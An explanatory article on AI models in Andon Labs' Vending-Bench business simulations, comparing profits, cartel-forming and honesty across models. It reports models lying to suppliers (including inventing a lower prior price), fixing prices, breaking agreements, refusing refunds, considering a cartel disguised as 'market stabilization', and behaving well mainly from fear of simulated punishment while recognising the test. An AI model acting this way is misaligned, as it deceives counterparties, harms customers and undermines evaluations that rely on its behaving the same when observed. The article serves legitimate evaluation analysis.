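|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Formed cartels | Deceptive |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside the top ten | Joined cartels, but less often | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Outside the top ten | Started cartels | Lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six games | Invented supplier bids, ignored complaints |
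| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None reported | Never lied |

The top ten is from the table Andon Labs displayed in late September 2026, when tenth place was $7,343. The most profitable model was honest, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty. But the table can't show how much money honesty costs, because the models also differ in how well they run a business.

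The single-seller test can't measure the profit lost by refusing to collude either, because a model with no rivals has nobody to collude with. In the harvest game, it would be the lone seller that already charges 6. Opus 5.5's refusal to join cartels therefore can't explain any of the almost $2,000 by which it trailed Opus 5 in that test.

### Why Opus 4.8 earned less

Opus 4.8 seems at first to have performed worse because of its restraint. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". The company found none of the deception it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and fewer cartels. But Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus models in the single-seller test, and lost to Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the arena.

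Andon Labs' explanations for why Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 have little to do with scruples. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. It also rewrote its strategy notes about a hundred times per run and filled its working memory so quickly that it had to keep summarising and discarding information. It did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning, but still worse than Opus 4.7.

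Anthropic had independently found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where a model acts on its own, for example against hidden instructions in the material it reads, but reported that its safeguards closed the gap in practice. In a post collected by Backlist, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs agreed that weakness against adversarial agents was one reason for the low score. Honesty towards others is a separate trait from gullibility towards dishonest suppliers, and Opus 4.8 seems to have lost most of its money through gullibility.

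Bargaining is the one place where honesty may have cost Opus 4.8 money. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. A later test showed that bluffing can work. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false figure. Andon Labs doesn't report how much of Opus 4.7's advantage came from lies and how much from asking firmly. A fairer test would compare two runs of the same model, one with an added instruction to deal honestly.

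Opus 4.8 did hold back in one sense. Customers in the arena nearly always bought the cheapest drink, but Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its competitors' and kept the price there after sales stopped, on the theory that it was a premium brand. This counts as restraint, since a lower price would have earned it more, but it came from a mistake about the market and mainly benefited its rivals.

Better behaviour did not always rest on principle, either. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, its reasoning was mostly about the risk of punishment in the simulation. It raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% when it did join one, and threatened a price war against sellers that broke the agreement. It often identified its setting as a simulation, so its treatment of real customers is hard to predict.

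### Cartels did not guarantee a win

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five arena games among Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8 but finished last. Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted one.

One possible reason is that a cartel also raises prices for sellers outside it, and an outsider can undercut the members while they hold back. But Fable 5 also did poorly when it ran a machine alone, so it may have lost because it was worse at the business.

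In other simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two models equally prone to collude would differ by that much about one time in ten, so the results suggest a difference but don't establish one. Fable 5's reasoning is harder to attribute to chance. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered a price agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization".

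Opus 5 did well in both tests, which makes its results easy to misread. Its $11,182 was a record for the single-seller test in July 2026, but it beat Opus 4.7 by only about $245, far less than the margin of error on either figure. GPT-6 Astra has since taken the record. In that month's multi-seller round, according to the Japanese technology news site TechFeed, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol at $7,400 and well ahead of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at $3,200. TechFeed also reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, while the other two broke three between them.

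TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* merges the two tests. It reports that Opus 5 set the $11,182 record in "competitive vending machine operation" while breaking agreements with rival agents. Opus 5 earned that sum in the test without rivals, and came second in the test where it broke agreements with them.

The count of agreements Opus 5 broke doesn't show who was harmed, either. Breaking a promise to deliver stock that a rival had paid for would have cheated the rival, but breaking a promise to keep prices high would have helped customers. Vending-Bench measures only the sellers' balances, so it leaves out what customers gain or lose.

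A seller can refuse to fix prices and still treat its suppliers unfairly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded in the four games they played against each other, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Yet in one of its single-seller runs, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting lower prices.
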